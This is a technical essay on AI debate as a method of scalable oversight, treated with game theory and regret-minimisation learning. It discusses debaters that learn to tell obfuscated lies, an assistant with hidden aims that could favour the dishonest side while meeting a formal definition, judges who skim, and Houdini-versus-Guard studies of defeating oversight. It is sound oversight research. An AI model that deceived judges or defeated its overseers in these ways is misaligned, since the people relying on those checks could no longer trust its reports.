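### Assistants with aims and humans who doubt them

Chen and colleagues' assistant has no aims of its own. The game with hidden texts shows why this matters. In that game, the user can lose every round even though the assistant always returns an exact best response, because the definition lets the assistant choose freely among equally good texts. An approximate oracle has even more freedom, because it can return any text within *δ* of the best. An assistant that wanted the other side to win could therefore meet the formal definition on every call.

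*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI models are more persuasive when they defend what they already believe, although they can defend other positions without special training. In the repeated-game model, such an assistant has a smaller *δ* on one side of a question than on the other. This helps the honest debater if the assistant's beliefs are true and harms it if they are false. The experiment measured persuasion on subjective questions, not the accuracy of the verdicts, so it could not show which effect is larger.

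The formal equality between an AI and an assisted human also requires the human to follow the assistant's advice. The human may be able to predict how the judge will react to a proposed text, but cannot confirm that no other text would do better. A sceptical human who rejects some good advice is weaker than the model assumes, while one who accepts all advice is only reading out the AI's arguments.

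*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies when a person can check an AI's claim instead of trusting it. Foster also co-wrote the debate model. In the newer model, the AI has unlimited computing power, the person has limited effort and expertise, and both can make mistakes. In one example, a conference organiser checks randomly chosen requirements to find out whether a schedule has conflicts. If the schedule has 20 requirements and breaks one, each check finds the problem with probability 1/20, so the organiser needs 59 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. But extra checks also make the organiser more likely to reject a correct schedule. If the organiser wrongly fails a correct entry 1% of the time and rejects the schedule after one failure, a correct schedule passes all 59 checks only 55% of the time.

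A debater has a far harder time checking that a text is a best response. Comparing it with one randomly chosen alternative might reveal a better text with probability as low as 1 in 2<sup>1760</sup>. People may also trust advice too readily. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which explanations from language models made people more efficient but led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

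### Unequal players

Both sides in the model have equally good oracles. Experiments often use equally capable debaters too. Carro and colleagues, for example, used Claude Opus 4.5 for both sides.

Outside the laboratory, one debater may have a better AI assistant than the other. Suppose that in the three-argument game from the previous section, the best honest case beats an obfuscated lie 60% of the time, but the honest debater's assistant finds only a weaker case that wins 40% of the time. By the earlier calculation, the honest debater's chance of winning a majority of 101 rounds then falls from 98% to 2%, even though the judge and the payoff matrix are the same.

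In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which is designed to protect the weaker side. As Elasky and colleagues describe it, the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest one gains no advantage from exponential resources. However, this design changes the rules of the debate, and Chen and colleagues note that it gives the judge access to correct human judgements, which the judge in their own model lacks.

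Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap between AI systems grows. They used four games in which one player, the Houdini, tries to defeat oversight and another, the Guard, tries to prevent it. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, where the Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two ratings:

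$$p \;=\; \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}$$

A Houdini with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of games. Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. This let the researchers compare general ability with skill in each role.

In the debate game, the debaters are the Houdinis and the judge is the Guard. The gap in ability is between the debaters and the judge, so the study does not cover a strong debater facing a weak one. Two debaters defended assigned, opposing answers over three turns each, and the judge read the transcript without seeing any source article. The questions came from four datasets, 20 from each.

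On three of the datasets, judges with higher general ratings did better, while debaters with higher ratings were no better at misleading them. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions, performance in both roles changed little with rating. Engels and colleagues had expected debaters' performance to stay flat because debate is adversarial. If both debaters improve together, better arguments for the false answer are offset by better arguments for the true one. This would no longer hold if one debater were stronger than the other.

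Engels and colleagues then estimated how often a chain of oversight would succeed, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. For a total gap of 400 points, their estimate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. The comparison is skewed in debate's favour, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games. The general ratings ran only from 1,103 to 1,377, so a gap of 400 points is wider than any the researchers tested. The strongest models they tested were from early 2025 and are well behind current ones.

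### Is the judge a player?

Chen and colleagues make the judge part of the payoffs, whereas *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) treats the human overseer as a player with costs and strategies. At each step, an AI agent either acts on its own ("play") or defers ("ask"), while the human either lets it proceed ("trust") or steps in ("oversee"). The human can change or stop the action only if the AI asks and the human oversees.

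Their main theorem applies to potential games, in which a single function changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever either player alone changes strategy. If the human also does not directly benefit from being asked more often, any switch from asking to acting that helps the AI cannot harm the human. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing.

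Overman and Bayati tested this version in a grid where the AI's usual route crossed lava. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the two players learnt to intervene in about 28% of steps. In a second test with software tools, another language model played the human, so nobody has yet shown that people would learn to coordinate this way.

The theorem does not apply to debate, because debaters want to win and the judge wants to be right, but the idea that oversight takes effort still applies. Suppose one debater is always honest, the other can choose to be honest or lie, and the judge can read closely or skim. The table gives invented numbers for the second debater's chance of winning.

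| | Judge reads closely | Judge skims |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest case** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Lie** | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The judge loses 1 point whenever a lie wins and 0.1 points for each close reading. If the debater is always honest, the judge skims, and the debater then does better by lying. If the debater always lies, the judge reads closely, and the debater then does better by being honest. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, with the judge reading half the debates closely and the debater lying in one out of six. A judge who chooses how much effort to make cannot eliminate lying, even though lying would be unprofitable if the judge always read closely.

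If the judge commits in advance to reading slightly more than half of the debates closely, honesty becomes the debater's best response, and the judge's average loss falls from 0.13 to about 0.05. This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits first and the other responds. Chen and colleagues' fixed matrices describe a judge who has committed in this way. An AI judge can keep this commitment if developers leave its weights and instructions unchanged during training, but a human judge who comes to expect honesty may start to skim.

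## Learning to debate with low regret

If the judge's habits stay fixed, so does the payoff matrix, and each debater only has to learn which texts earn the most against an opponent who is also learning. The usual measure of success is external regret, which is the regret calculated earlier for the two-program debate. Over *T* rounds it is

$$\text{ExternalRegret} \;=\; \max_k \sum_{t=1}^{T} A(k, j_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} A(x_t, j_t)$$

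The first sum is the payoff text *k* would have received against the opponent's strategies *j*<sub>*t*</sub>, and the second is the average payoff of the debater's own mixed strategies *x*<sub>*t*</sub>. The formula treats the opponent's play as fixed, although a real opponent would adapt to a debater who always said the same thing.

A debater who picks each text by a deterministic rule cannot guarantee low external regret. In Hartline's short proof, an adversary predicts each choice and makes that text earn 0 and every other text earn 1. After *T* rounds, the debater has earned nothing. But it chose at least one text in at most half the rounds, and playing that text every round would have earned at least *T*/2.

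### Following the perturbed leader

Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient algorithms for online decision problems*, analysed a randomised method called Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, which closely resembles one that James Hannan published in the 1950s. Applied to debate, it has four steps:

1. Keep a running total for every text, starting at 0.
2. At the start of each round, draw a random bonus for every text from an exponential distribution with mean 1/*ε*. Small bonuses are common and large ones are rare.
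3. Submit the text with the highest sum of total and bonus.
4. After seeing the opponent's text, add to each total what that text would have earned against it, and discard the bonuses.

Chen and colleagues leave the totals and bonuses to the smooth oracle, so the debater stores only the opponent's past texts and calls the oracle once per round.

The expected regret is at most of order √(*T* ln *N*), where *N* is the number of texts. The bound on regret per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* and depends on *N* only through its logarithm.

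The proof compares the debater with an imaginary one who sees the result of each round before choosing, then plays the leader, meaning the text with the highest total payoff including that round. This imaginary debater never does worse than the best fixed text. Before each round, the new leader's total was no higher than the old leader's, and the round then added the new leader's payoff to it. The highest total therefore rises by no more than that payoff, which the imaginary debater collects.

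A real debater has to choose before the round, but the bonuses make it usually choose the same text as the imaginary debater. Because the bonuses are exponentially distributed, the text that leads after they are added is ahead by more than 1 with probability at least 1 − *ε*. One round changes the gap between two totals by at most 1, so a text with such a lead stays ahead, and both debaters choose it. On average, they choose differently in at most a fraction *ε* of rounds, so the real debater scores at most *εT* less than the imaginary one.

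The bonuses also do some harm, because a poor text with a large bonus can look like the leader. This costs at most the size of the largest bonus, which averages no more than (1 + ln *N*)/*ε*. The logarithm appears here because the largest of *N* exponential draws grows very slowly with *N*. Adding the two costs gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ExternalRegret}] \;\le\; \varepsilon T + \frac{1+\ln N}{\varepsilon} \;=\; 2\sqrt{T(1+\ln N)} \quad\text{when}\quad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{1+\ln N}{T}}$$

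More noise makes the debater's choice more stable but also makes the debater slower to recognise a good text. This value of *ε* balances the two effects. A debater who doesn't know *T* in advance can increase the noise in proportion to √*t* over the rounds, as Hannan did.

The algorithm in Chen and colleagues' paper draws its random bonuses once, before the first round, and reuses them. That is enough if the opponent's moves are fixed in advance. But Kalai and Vempala warn that an opponent who reacts to earlier choices could work out the bonuses and exploit them, so a debater facing another learner needs to draw new ones every round.

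The oracle must also be very accurate. If its text can fall short of the best total by *δ*, the same proof allows an extra *δ* of regret in every round. Even when the total is several thousand wins, an error of 0.1 keeps the guaranteed regret per round from falling below 0.1. Kalai and Vempala found a similar problem with proportional errors. If each solution has a loss up to 1% higher than the best one, their general guarantee weakens by a factor of 1.01 per round, which compounds to about 21,000 over 1,000 rounds.

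### What two learners reach together

When both debaters have low regret, their play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator draws a pair of texts from a joint distribution and privately recommends one to each debater. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither debater would rather commit to a fixed text before hearing the recommendation.

Hartline shows that this condition is equivalent to low regret. If the mediator picks a past round at random and recommends that each debater repeat what it played in that round, the most a debater could gain by committing to a fixed text instead is its regret per round. So when both debaters have low regret, neither can gain much by committing to a fixed text.

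In a zero-sum debate, the debaters' average strategies also form an approximate Nash equilibrium. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) derives this from the coarse correlated equilibrium. A debater's average strategy, also called its marginal strategy, is how often it played each text, regardless of what the opponent did in the same rounds. A debater who commits to a fixed text ignores the recommendation, so it faces only the opponent's marginal strategy. Because one debater's loss is the other's gain, replacing the joint play with independent draws from the marginal strategies changes the average payoff by at most 0.05 in this example. Neither debater could therefore gain more than 0.1 by leaving its marginal strategy.

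In a zero-sum game, the marginals of a coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium, but the joint distribution need not be one, because the debaters' choices can be correlated. Chen and colleagues omit this distinction when they write that all coarse correlated equilibria of zero-sum games are Nash equilibria, and Hartline also treats the two as the same.

Rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. Hartline describes a cycle in which two players take turns switching to their best response. Hartline's variant of the game penalises ties, but the same cycle occurs in the ordinary zero-sum game. Starting from rock against scissors, the second player switches to paper, the first to scissors, the second to rock, and so on through all six pairs that aren't ties. Each player uses each move a third of the time and wins half the rounds. No fixed move would have done better on average, so the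 cycle is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and its marginals are the game's Nash equilibrium. But the players never tie, whereas independent players with the same marginals would tie in a third of rounds.

### Honest and dishonest equilibria

Another low-regret method, exponential weights, makes the learning easy to calculate. Freund and Schapire (1999), in *Adaptive game playing using multiplicative weights*, showed that a method of this kind brings a player's average loss close to that of the best fixed strategy, with a bound that holds for any opponent and any finite number of rounds. The probability of playing text *i* is

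$$P(i) \;=\; \frac{e^{\eta S(i)}}{\sum_k e^{\eta S(k)}}$$

where *S*(*i*) is the text's total so far and *η* is the learning rate. By the Gumbel identity from the previous section, this is the same as following the perturbed leader with Gumbel noise of scale 1/*η*.

In the three-argument game, a debater chooses between an honest case (H), a plain lie (L) and an obfuscated lie (O). The honest case beats the obfuscated lie with probability *q*. The table shows the totals and resulting probabilities when the opponent plays O for 20 rounds and the debater's learning rate is 0.5.

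| | H | L | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total if *q* = 0.6 | 12 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability of playing it next | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| Total if *q* = 0.4 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Probability of playing it next | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.576 |

After 100 rounds with the same learning method, the debater makes the honest case 99.3% of the time if *q* is 0.6, and tells the obfuscated lie 98.7% of the time if *q* is 0.4. Low regret leads to the equilibrium that the judge's habits create, whether or not that equilibrium is honest.

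When *q* is 0.4, the debater in the table is also no more likely to choose the honest case than the plain lie. Honesty beats plain lies 80% of the time, but the debater never observes this because this opponent never tells a plain lie.

Results from early in training can mislead. Suppose *q* is 0.4 and both debaters start with equal probabilities, learn at a rate of 0.5, and update on their expected payoffs against each other's mixed strategies. The probability of an honest case rises from 33% to 39% over the first 11 rounds, because plain lies are still common and honesty does well against them. As plain lies disappear, obfuscation does better than honesty, and by round 100 the honest probability is about 1%. A developer who stopped measuring after ten rounds would conclude that training was making the debaters more honest.

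### How many rounds it takes

Ignoring constant factors, regret per round falls to a target *r* after about (ln *N*)/*r*<sup>2</sup> rounds. For *N* = 2<sup>1700</sup>, ln *N* is about 1,178, so a target of 0.05 takes about 470,000 rounds. Including the factor of 2 from the bound above raises this to about 1.9 million. Halving the target quadruples the number of rounds, and doubling the length of the texts doubles it.

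A regret of 0.05 may still be too high to ensure honesty. In the three-argument game with *q* = 0.6, honesty is the dominant strategy, but a lie can reduce a debater's payoff for that round by as little as 0.1. A debater with a regret of 0.05 per round could therefore lie in half of all rounds. To guarantee lies in no more than 1% of rounds, regret must fall to 0.001, which takes about 1.2 billion rounds even with the constants set to 1. The smaller the advantage of honesty, the longer the debaters must train before a developer can learn much about their behaviour from the equilibrium.

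The budget also depends on what counts as a strategy. If the choices are all possible settings of a model with a billion 16-bit parameters, *N* is 2<sup>16 billion</sup>, and guaranteeing a regret of 0.05 takes about 4.4 trillion rounds. These guarantees cover the worst case, and actual debaters may learn much faster.

A more serious difficulty is that the method needs to know what every text would have earned, including those that nobody submitted. In training, a debater usually sees only the verdict on the debate that took place. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback, after slot machines whose payouts a gambler discovers only by playing them. For *k* choices and *T* rounds, Hartline cites a bound on regret per round of

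$$2.63\sqrt{\frac{k\ln k}{T}}$$

With the three arguments, this bound reaches 0.05 after about 9,100 rounds, compared with about 1,800 for exponential weights when the debater sees every payoff. With 2<sup>1700</sup> texts, it takes more than 2<sup>1700</sup> rounds, because *k* now appears outside the logarithm. The smooth oracle avoids needing so many rounds only because the model assumes that it already has information about how the judge would react to texts that nobody has tried. A language model could partly make up for the missing information by generalising from similar arguments, but Chen and colleagues' theorem does not cover that kind of learning.

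### Signs that learning has failed

Regret that grows in proportion to *T* is the clearest sign of failure, since regret per round then levels off above zero. For example, the debater that always made the best response to past play kept losing 0.2 per round to an opponent that could predict its choices.

Developers cannot measure regret exactly in a language game, because they would need to find the best of 2<sup>1700</sup> texts. But they can save the opponent's past texts, try some alternatives against them and ask the judge for new verdicts. If one alternative would have won far more often, the debater's regret is high. If none would have, regret may still be high, because a better text may exist among those they didn't try.

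Cycling is hard to spot from win rates. In rock-paper-scissors, both players win half the rounds throughout the cycle, and their average strategies approach the equilibrium. But their moves never settle, and anyone who knows the cycle can beat the next one. Irving and colleagues worried about alternation between honesty and lying, which would be such a cycle. Developers can test for cycling by playing the newest model against many saved versions. If it beats recent versions but loses to some much older ones, training may be cycling.

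The guarantee covers the average of all the strategies used in training, but developers normally deploy the final model. To use that average, a developer would have to save every version and pick one at random for each debate. If the strategies cycle between honest and dishonest play, some of the saved versions will be dishonest.

### Does competitive debate have linear regret?

*From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the √*T* bound. It proposes ECON, in which several language models answer a question separately and a coordinator combines their answers. The paper derives regret of order √*T* for ECON, and argues in an appendix that regret in competitive debate must grow at least in proportion to *T*. Most of the debate systems it compares with ECON aim for consensus, but the appendix models debate as a zero-sum or constant-sum game.

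The argument rests on a lemma about persistent suboptimality. The lemma's assumptions are that the game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, that the agents use no-regret algorithms and that they are uncertain about their opponents' strategies. Its conclusion is that, in every round after a certain point, each agent's choice is on average worse than the best available one by at least some constant amount. Over *T* rounds, these losses add up to regret that grows linearly with *T*.

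The lemma is consistent with Kalai and Vempala's bound because the bound is on external regret, which compares a debater with one fixed text over all rounds, while the lemma compares each choice with the best reply to what the opponents did in that round.

The two-program debate shows how much these measures can differ. At equilibrium, debater A wins 60% of the time, and always arguing security or always arguing speed would do no better, so A's expected external regret is zero. But if A could see debater B's topic before choosing, A would win 70% of the rounds in which B prepared on security and 90% of those in which B prepared on speed, or 80% overall. By the lemma's measure, A therefore has an average regret of 0.2 per round, however many rounds are played, even though no one could do better without seeing B's choice. Kalai and Vempala note that it is impossible, in general, to compete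 with a strategy that may change every round.

The linear claim also fails under the definition of regret that Xie and colleagues give in their main text. They define an agent's regret as its value at equilibrium minus the value it actually gets, and total regret as the sum over all agents. In a constant-sum game, the agents' values always add up to the same number, so if one agent gets less than its equilibrium value, the others together get that much more. Total regret is therefore zero however the agents play, and cannot grow with *T*.

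## Reaching correlated equilibrium when debate is not zero-sum

In a zero-sum debate, if both debaters have low external regret, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Low external regret guarantees much less when the debaters can gain or lose together. Suppose a judge rewards each debater for how much its contribution helped. Each debater can press, by contesting everything the opponent says, or yield, by accepting the opponent's sound points. If both press, the judge learns nothing and rewards neither. The table gives invented payoffs, with debater A's first.

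| | B presses | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A presses** | 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.2 |
| **A yields** | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.6 |

The best response to pressing is to yield, and the best response to yielding is to press. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in fixed choices, where one debater presses and earns 0.7 while the other yields and earns 0.2. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each debater yields two-thirds of the time. Pressing and yielding then both earn about 0.47. Because the debaters randomise independently, they both press in one round out of nine.

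A mediator can prevent that. Suppose the mediator picks one of the other three outcomes, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each debater its own part. Each debater then earns (0.7 + 0.2 + 0.6)/3 = 0.5 on average, provided that both obey. To check that they will, consider what each recommendation reveals:

- A debater who hears "press" knows that the opponent will yield. Pressing earns 0.7 and yielding would earn 0.6.
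- A debater who hears "yield" knows that the opponent is equally likely to press or yield. Yielding earns (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4 and pressing would earn (0 + 0.7)/2 = 0.35.

Neither debater gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium. The mediator could raise the average to 0.525 by recommending that both yield in half the rounds. If it recommended this more often, a debater told to yield would do better to press.

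Debaters in training have no mediator, but their choices can still become correlated because both react to the same past rounds. Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute than Nash equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that the conditions for obedience are linear in the outcome probabilities, so a linear program can find a solution in polynomial time.

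### What external regret misses

With only two arguments, every coarse correlated equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, because a debater who replaces "press" with "yield" wherever it occurs always yields. With a third argument, the two kinds of equilibrium can differ. Suppose a debater can also pad, which means yielding but wasting part of the turn on filler. Padding has the same effect on the opponent as yielding but always earns the debater 0.05 less.

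Suppose the debaters repeat a three-round cycle in which A presses while B yields, then B presses while A yields, then both pad. Each debater earns 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.55 = 1.45 per cycle. Against the same opposing play, always pressing or always yielding would have earned 1.4, and always padding 1.25. No fixed argument earns as much as the cycle, so each debater's external regret is negative and the play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet both debaters pad in a third of their rounds, even though padding earns less than yielding whatever the opponent does.

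Internal regret detects the mistake. It measures how much more a debater would have earned by replacing one text *i* with one other text *k* wherever it used *i*:

$$\text{InternalRegret} \;=\; \max_{i,k} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t(i)\,\big[A(k,j_t)-A(i,j_t)\big]$$

Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub>(*i*) is the probability of playing text *i* in round *t*. Over 300 rounds of the cycle, both debaters pad in 100. Each debater would have earned 0.7 instead of 0.55 in each of those rounds by pressing while the other padded, so each has an internal regret of 15, or 0.05 per round averaged over all 300.

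Swap regret allows every text to have its own substitute and adds up the gains:

$$\text{SwapRegret} \;=\; \sum_{i} \max_{k} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t(i)\,\big[A(k,j_t)-A(i,j_t)\big]$$

In the cycle, swap regret is also 15, because no other replacement helps. In general, swap regret is between 1 and *N* times internal regret, where *N* is the number of texts. It is also at least as large as external regret, because replacing every text with the same one is a special case of swapping.

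Swap regret directly measures the distance from correlated equilibrium. Suppose again that a mediator picks a random past round and tells each debater to repeat what it played then. A debater told to play text *i* could switch to whichever text would have done best against the opponent's play in the rounds where the debater played *i*. The debater's swap regret per round is its average gain from making the best switch for every text. If both debaters' swap regret per round approaches zero, their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

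In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) trace these ideas to three papers. Foster and Vohra introduced internal regret in 1997. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that joint play converges to correlated equilibrium when all players minimise internal regret. Blum and Mansour introduced swap regret in 2007 and showed how to build a method with low swap regret from methods for minimising external regret.

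None of these results determines which correlated equilibrium the debaters reach. In the game with pressing and yielding, both debaters could have zero swap regret while A presses in every round and gets 0.7, and B yields in every round and gets 0.2.

### Learning which substitutions to make

Chen and colleagues minimise internal regret by treating each substitution as a choice in its own right. With *N* texts, there are about *N*<sup>2</sup> substitutions of the form "replace *i* with *k*". Their algorithm needs a different smooth oracle from the one in the previous section. This oracle receives both debaters' past strategies, adds a separate random number to the total that each substitution would have earned, and returns the substitution with the highest result. Each round has four steps:

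1. The debater calls the oracle *S* times, with fresh noise each time. Each call returns one substitution.
2. The debater weights each substitution by the share of calls that returned it. All other substitutions have weight zero.
3. The debater solves a linear program to find a fixed point, which is a mixed strategy that the weighted substitutions leave unchanged.
4. The debater plays that strategy, sees the opponent's, and adds both to the record.

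Suppose ten calls return "replace padding with yielding" six times, "replace yielding with pressing" three times, and "replace pressing with yielding" once. These move 60% of padding's probability to yielding, 30% of yielding's to pressing, and 10% of pressing's to yielding. Nothing moves probability to padding, so padding has zero probability at a fixed point. The other two flows cancel when 0.1 times the probability of pressing equals 0.3 times the probability of yielding, so the debater presses 75% of the time and yields 25% of the time.

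The fixed point turns internal regret into external regret over substitutions. Let *u*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*) be the payoff of strategy *x* in round *t*, let *φ* be any single substitution, and let *φ*<sub>*α*</sub> be the weighted mixture that the debater used in that round. The gain from applying *φ* splits into two parts:

$$u_t(\phi(x_t)) - u_t(x_t) \;=\; \big[u_t(\phi(x_t)) - u_t(\phi_{\alpha}(x_t))\big] \;+\; \big[u_t(\phi_{\alpha}(x_t)) - u_t(x_t)\big]$$

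The second bracket is zero because the mixture leaves *x*<sub>*t*</sub> unchanged. The first bracket, summed over all rounds, is ordinary external regret, because it compares one fixed substitution with the mixtures the debater chose. Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader keeps this regret at order √(*T* ln *N*), because ln(*N*<sup>2</sup>) is only twice ln *N*.

A debater can carry out these steps only because the mixture is sparse. With Gumbel noise, the average over infinitely many oracle calls would be a softmax that gives some weight to every substitution. For *N* = 2<sup>1700</sup>, there would be about 2<sup>3400</sup> weights, and the fixed point would have 2<sup>1700</sup> unknown probabilities. A sample of *S* calls returns at most *S* different substitutions, and each involves two texts, so the linear program has at most 2*S* unknowns.

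Chen and colleagues prove that with *S* = *T* ln(*T*/*δ*) calls per round, the sampled mixture's payoff is within 1/√*T* of the full mixture's in every round, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. The errors add up to at most √*T*, which does not change the order of the bound. *S* grows with the number of rounds but does not depend on *N*.

For the budget of 470,000 rounds from the previous section and a 5% chance of failure, *S* is about 7.6 million. The run takes roughly 3.6 trillion oracle calls, compared with 470,000 for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader. At 1,000 calls per second, it would last more than a century. Each round also requires solving a linear program with up to 15 million unknowns. The estimate of 3.6 trillion calls is too low, because choosing among *N*<sup>2</sup> substitutions instead of *N* texts doubles the logarithm in the regret bound. That doubles the number of rounds and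 raises the total to about 15 trillion calls. Hazan said in his talk that the algorithm was not yet practical, but he expected that its ideas about where to add randomness would improve debate.

### How the equilibrium claim changed

Hazan also presented low internal regret as a way to compute a correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in the logarithm of the number of strategies. The first version of the paper contained a matching corollary that if both players use the algorithm, their joint play is with high probability a correlated equilibrium up to an error of order √(ln *N*/*T*).

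That version defined correlated equilibrium by single substitutions, so an error of 0.05 means a debater can gain at most 0.05 by replacing one text with another. But a debater who can replace one text can replace all of them, and the gains add up. With three texts the difference is small, but with 2<sup>1700</sup> it is large enough to make the guarantee meaningless. In the later version, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that converting internal regret into an equilibrium multiplies the error bound by *N*. The debaters would need about 2<sup>3419</sup> rounds to guarantee an error of 0.05 against all replacements at once.

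The later version also points out that random text has tiny internal regret. A debater who chooses uniformly among all *N* texts plays each with probability 1/*N*, so replacing any one of them with another gains at most *T*/*N* over *T* rounds. For 470,000 rounds and 2<sup>1700</sup> texts, this is about 2<sup>−1681</sup>. The debater can achieve it by writing gibberish, without an oracle or any learning.

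The earlier version's linear program even permits this result. A solution can give zero probability to every text in the sampled substitutions and spread the probability evenly over all the others. No sampled substitution affects those other texts, so the strategy is a valid fixed point. The later version restricts the strategy to the sampled texts. It also adds *N* substitutions, each replacing every text with a single one, so the same algorithm keeps external regret low as well. A debater who writes only gibberish would have high external regret, because always writing one good text would have earned far more.

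Low external and low internal regret together do not guarantee a correlated equilibrium. In the three-round cycle, suppose that whenever a debater pads, it picks one of 2<sup>1000</sup> wordings at random. External regret stays below zero, and internal regret falls to almost zero because replacing one wording affects almost none of the rounds. But replacing every padded wording with pressing would gain 0.05 per round, however long the debaters play.

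For swap regret, the later version proves a useful bound only in a structured case, where at most *r* texts ever earn more than a small amount *ρ*. Buzaglo and colleagues give the bound as being of order

$$\rho T + r\sqrt{T\log N}$$

If *ρ* is 0.01 and *r* is 10, this guarantees a swap regret of at most 0.05 per round after about 74 million rounds, with constants set to 1. If *ρ* is 0.1, the guaranteed limit never falls below 0.1.

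### The hidden game problem

Buzaglo and colleagues remove the requirement that *ρ* be small. In their hidden game problem, a debater has a set of *r* texts that always earn more than the rest, but does not know which texts are in the set or how many there are. Texts in the set earn between 1 and 1 + *ρ*, and all others earn between 0 and *ρ*, where *ρ* can be any constant below 1.

A best response to any record of past play must belong to the hidden set, because nothing outside the set earns as much. The debater can therefore find hidden texts with just an exact best-response oracle. The method starts with a candidate set containing one arbitrary text. For each candidate, the debater asks the oracle which text would have done best in the rounds where it played that candidate, weighting each round by the probability it gave the candidate. It adds the answers to the candidate set and restarts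 a swap-regret learner on the enlarged set.

The set can be small enough for the learner inside it to use Blum and Mansour's method, which assigns a separate external-regret learner to each text. The learner for text *i* proposes a distribution over replacements for *i*, and its payoffs are weighted by how often the debater plays *i*. The proposals form a matrix, and the debater plays a strategy that the matrix leaves unchanged, as in Chen and colleagues' algorithm. With *r* texts, the swap regret is of order √(*T r* log *r*).

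If the candidate set grows up to *r* times, the learner restarts up to *r* times, and the bounds for the separate periods add up to at most

$$r\sqrt{T\,r\log r} \;=\; \sqrt{T\,r^3\log r}$$

The formula no longer includes the total number of texts. For a hidden set of *r* = 10 texts and a swap regret of 0.05 per round, *T* is about 920,000 rounds with constants set to 1. *T* grows slightly faster than the cube of *r*, so a hidden set of 100 texts would take about 1.8 billion rounds.

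To make the method perform reasonably even when no hidden set exists, Buzaglo and colleagues combine the search with Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader over all *N* texts. Another low-regret learner sets the weight of each part, and the debater again plays a fixed point of the combination. They state that external regret is of order √(*T* log *N*) in every game, and that swap regret is of order √(*T r*<sup>3</sup> log *r*) whenever a hidden set exists. Each round takes time polynomial in *T* and independent of *N*, counting an oracle call as one step.

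### Two gaps in the proof

The proof first claims that the candidate set never contains a text from outside the hidden set. Its argument covers the texts that the search adds later, but not the arbitrary text it starts with, which is almost certainly outside the hidden set. The gap is easy to repair by allowing the candidate set at most *r* + 1 members instead of *r*, which raises the estimate for *r* = 10 from 920,000 rounds to about 1.3 million.

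The other gap is more serious. The algorithm stops adding texts after log *T* rounds, which is between 14 and 20 rounds when *T* is 920,000, depending on the base of the logarithm. The proof divides play into periods between additions and bounds the swap regret in every period except the last, which contains nearly all the rounds.

For example, suppose *ρ* is 0.2 and the hidden set contains two texts, *a* and *b*. For the first 20 rounds, the opponent plays a text against which *a* earns 1.2 and *b* earns 1. The search adds *a* and stops. The opponent then switches to a text against which *a* earns 1 and *b* earns 1.2. A debater who uses only the candidate set never discovers *b* and loses 0.2 in every remaining round. After 920,000 rounds, the debater's swap regret is about 184,000, while the stated bound is of order 2,300.

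The combined algorithm would handle this particular opponent because its Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader component searches all texts and would find *b*. But the proof of its swap-regret bound uses the same division into periods and has the same gap.

Counting expansions of the set instead of rounds would close the gap when *r* is small. In a remark, Buzaglo and colleagues describe the limit as a cap on the number of times the set can expand, but their algorithm stops after that number of rounds. Every expansion adds at least one hidden text, so a hidden set of ten texts needs at most ten expansions, below the cap of 14. The search could then continue for as long as necessary, and the argument for the earlier periods would also cover the last one. For a hidden set much larger than log *T*, the cap could still end the search too early.

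### What the hidden set contains

A text belongs to the hidden set because the judge rewards it more, whether or not it is true. Buzaglo and colleagues suggest grammatically correct sentences as an example, which can be false. Suppose we add gibberish to the earlier three-argument game, and it does worse than an honest case, a plain lie or an obfuscated lie against every opposing text. If an honest case beats an obfuscated lie only 40% of the time, a debater who finds the other three arguments and learns with low swap regret will end up telling obfuscated lies.

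There are also far too many grammatical sentences for the bound to help. The earlier estimate left about 2<sup>700</sup> distinct 100-word texts even after discarding almost everything as duplicates. The guarantee is useful only if *r*<sup>3</sup> log *r* is much smaller than the number of rounds, so with a million rounds the hidden set can contain perhaps ten texts. The model might fit a debate where only a few broad lines of argument matter, regardless of wording, but someone would first have to group texts into those lines.

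The assumption also conflicts with ordinary zero-sum debate. It requires every hidden text to earn more than every other text, even when they face different opponents. But two debaters who both write gibberish each win half the time, and so do two who both argue well. If payoffs always add up to 1, the two debaters cannot both have hidden sets in this sense. The assumption can hold in general-sum debates, where the judge can give both debaters low scores.

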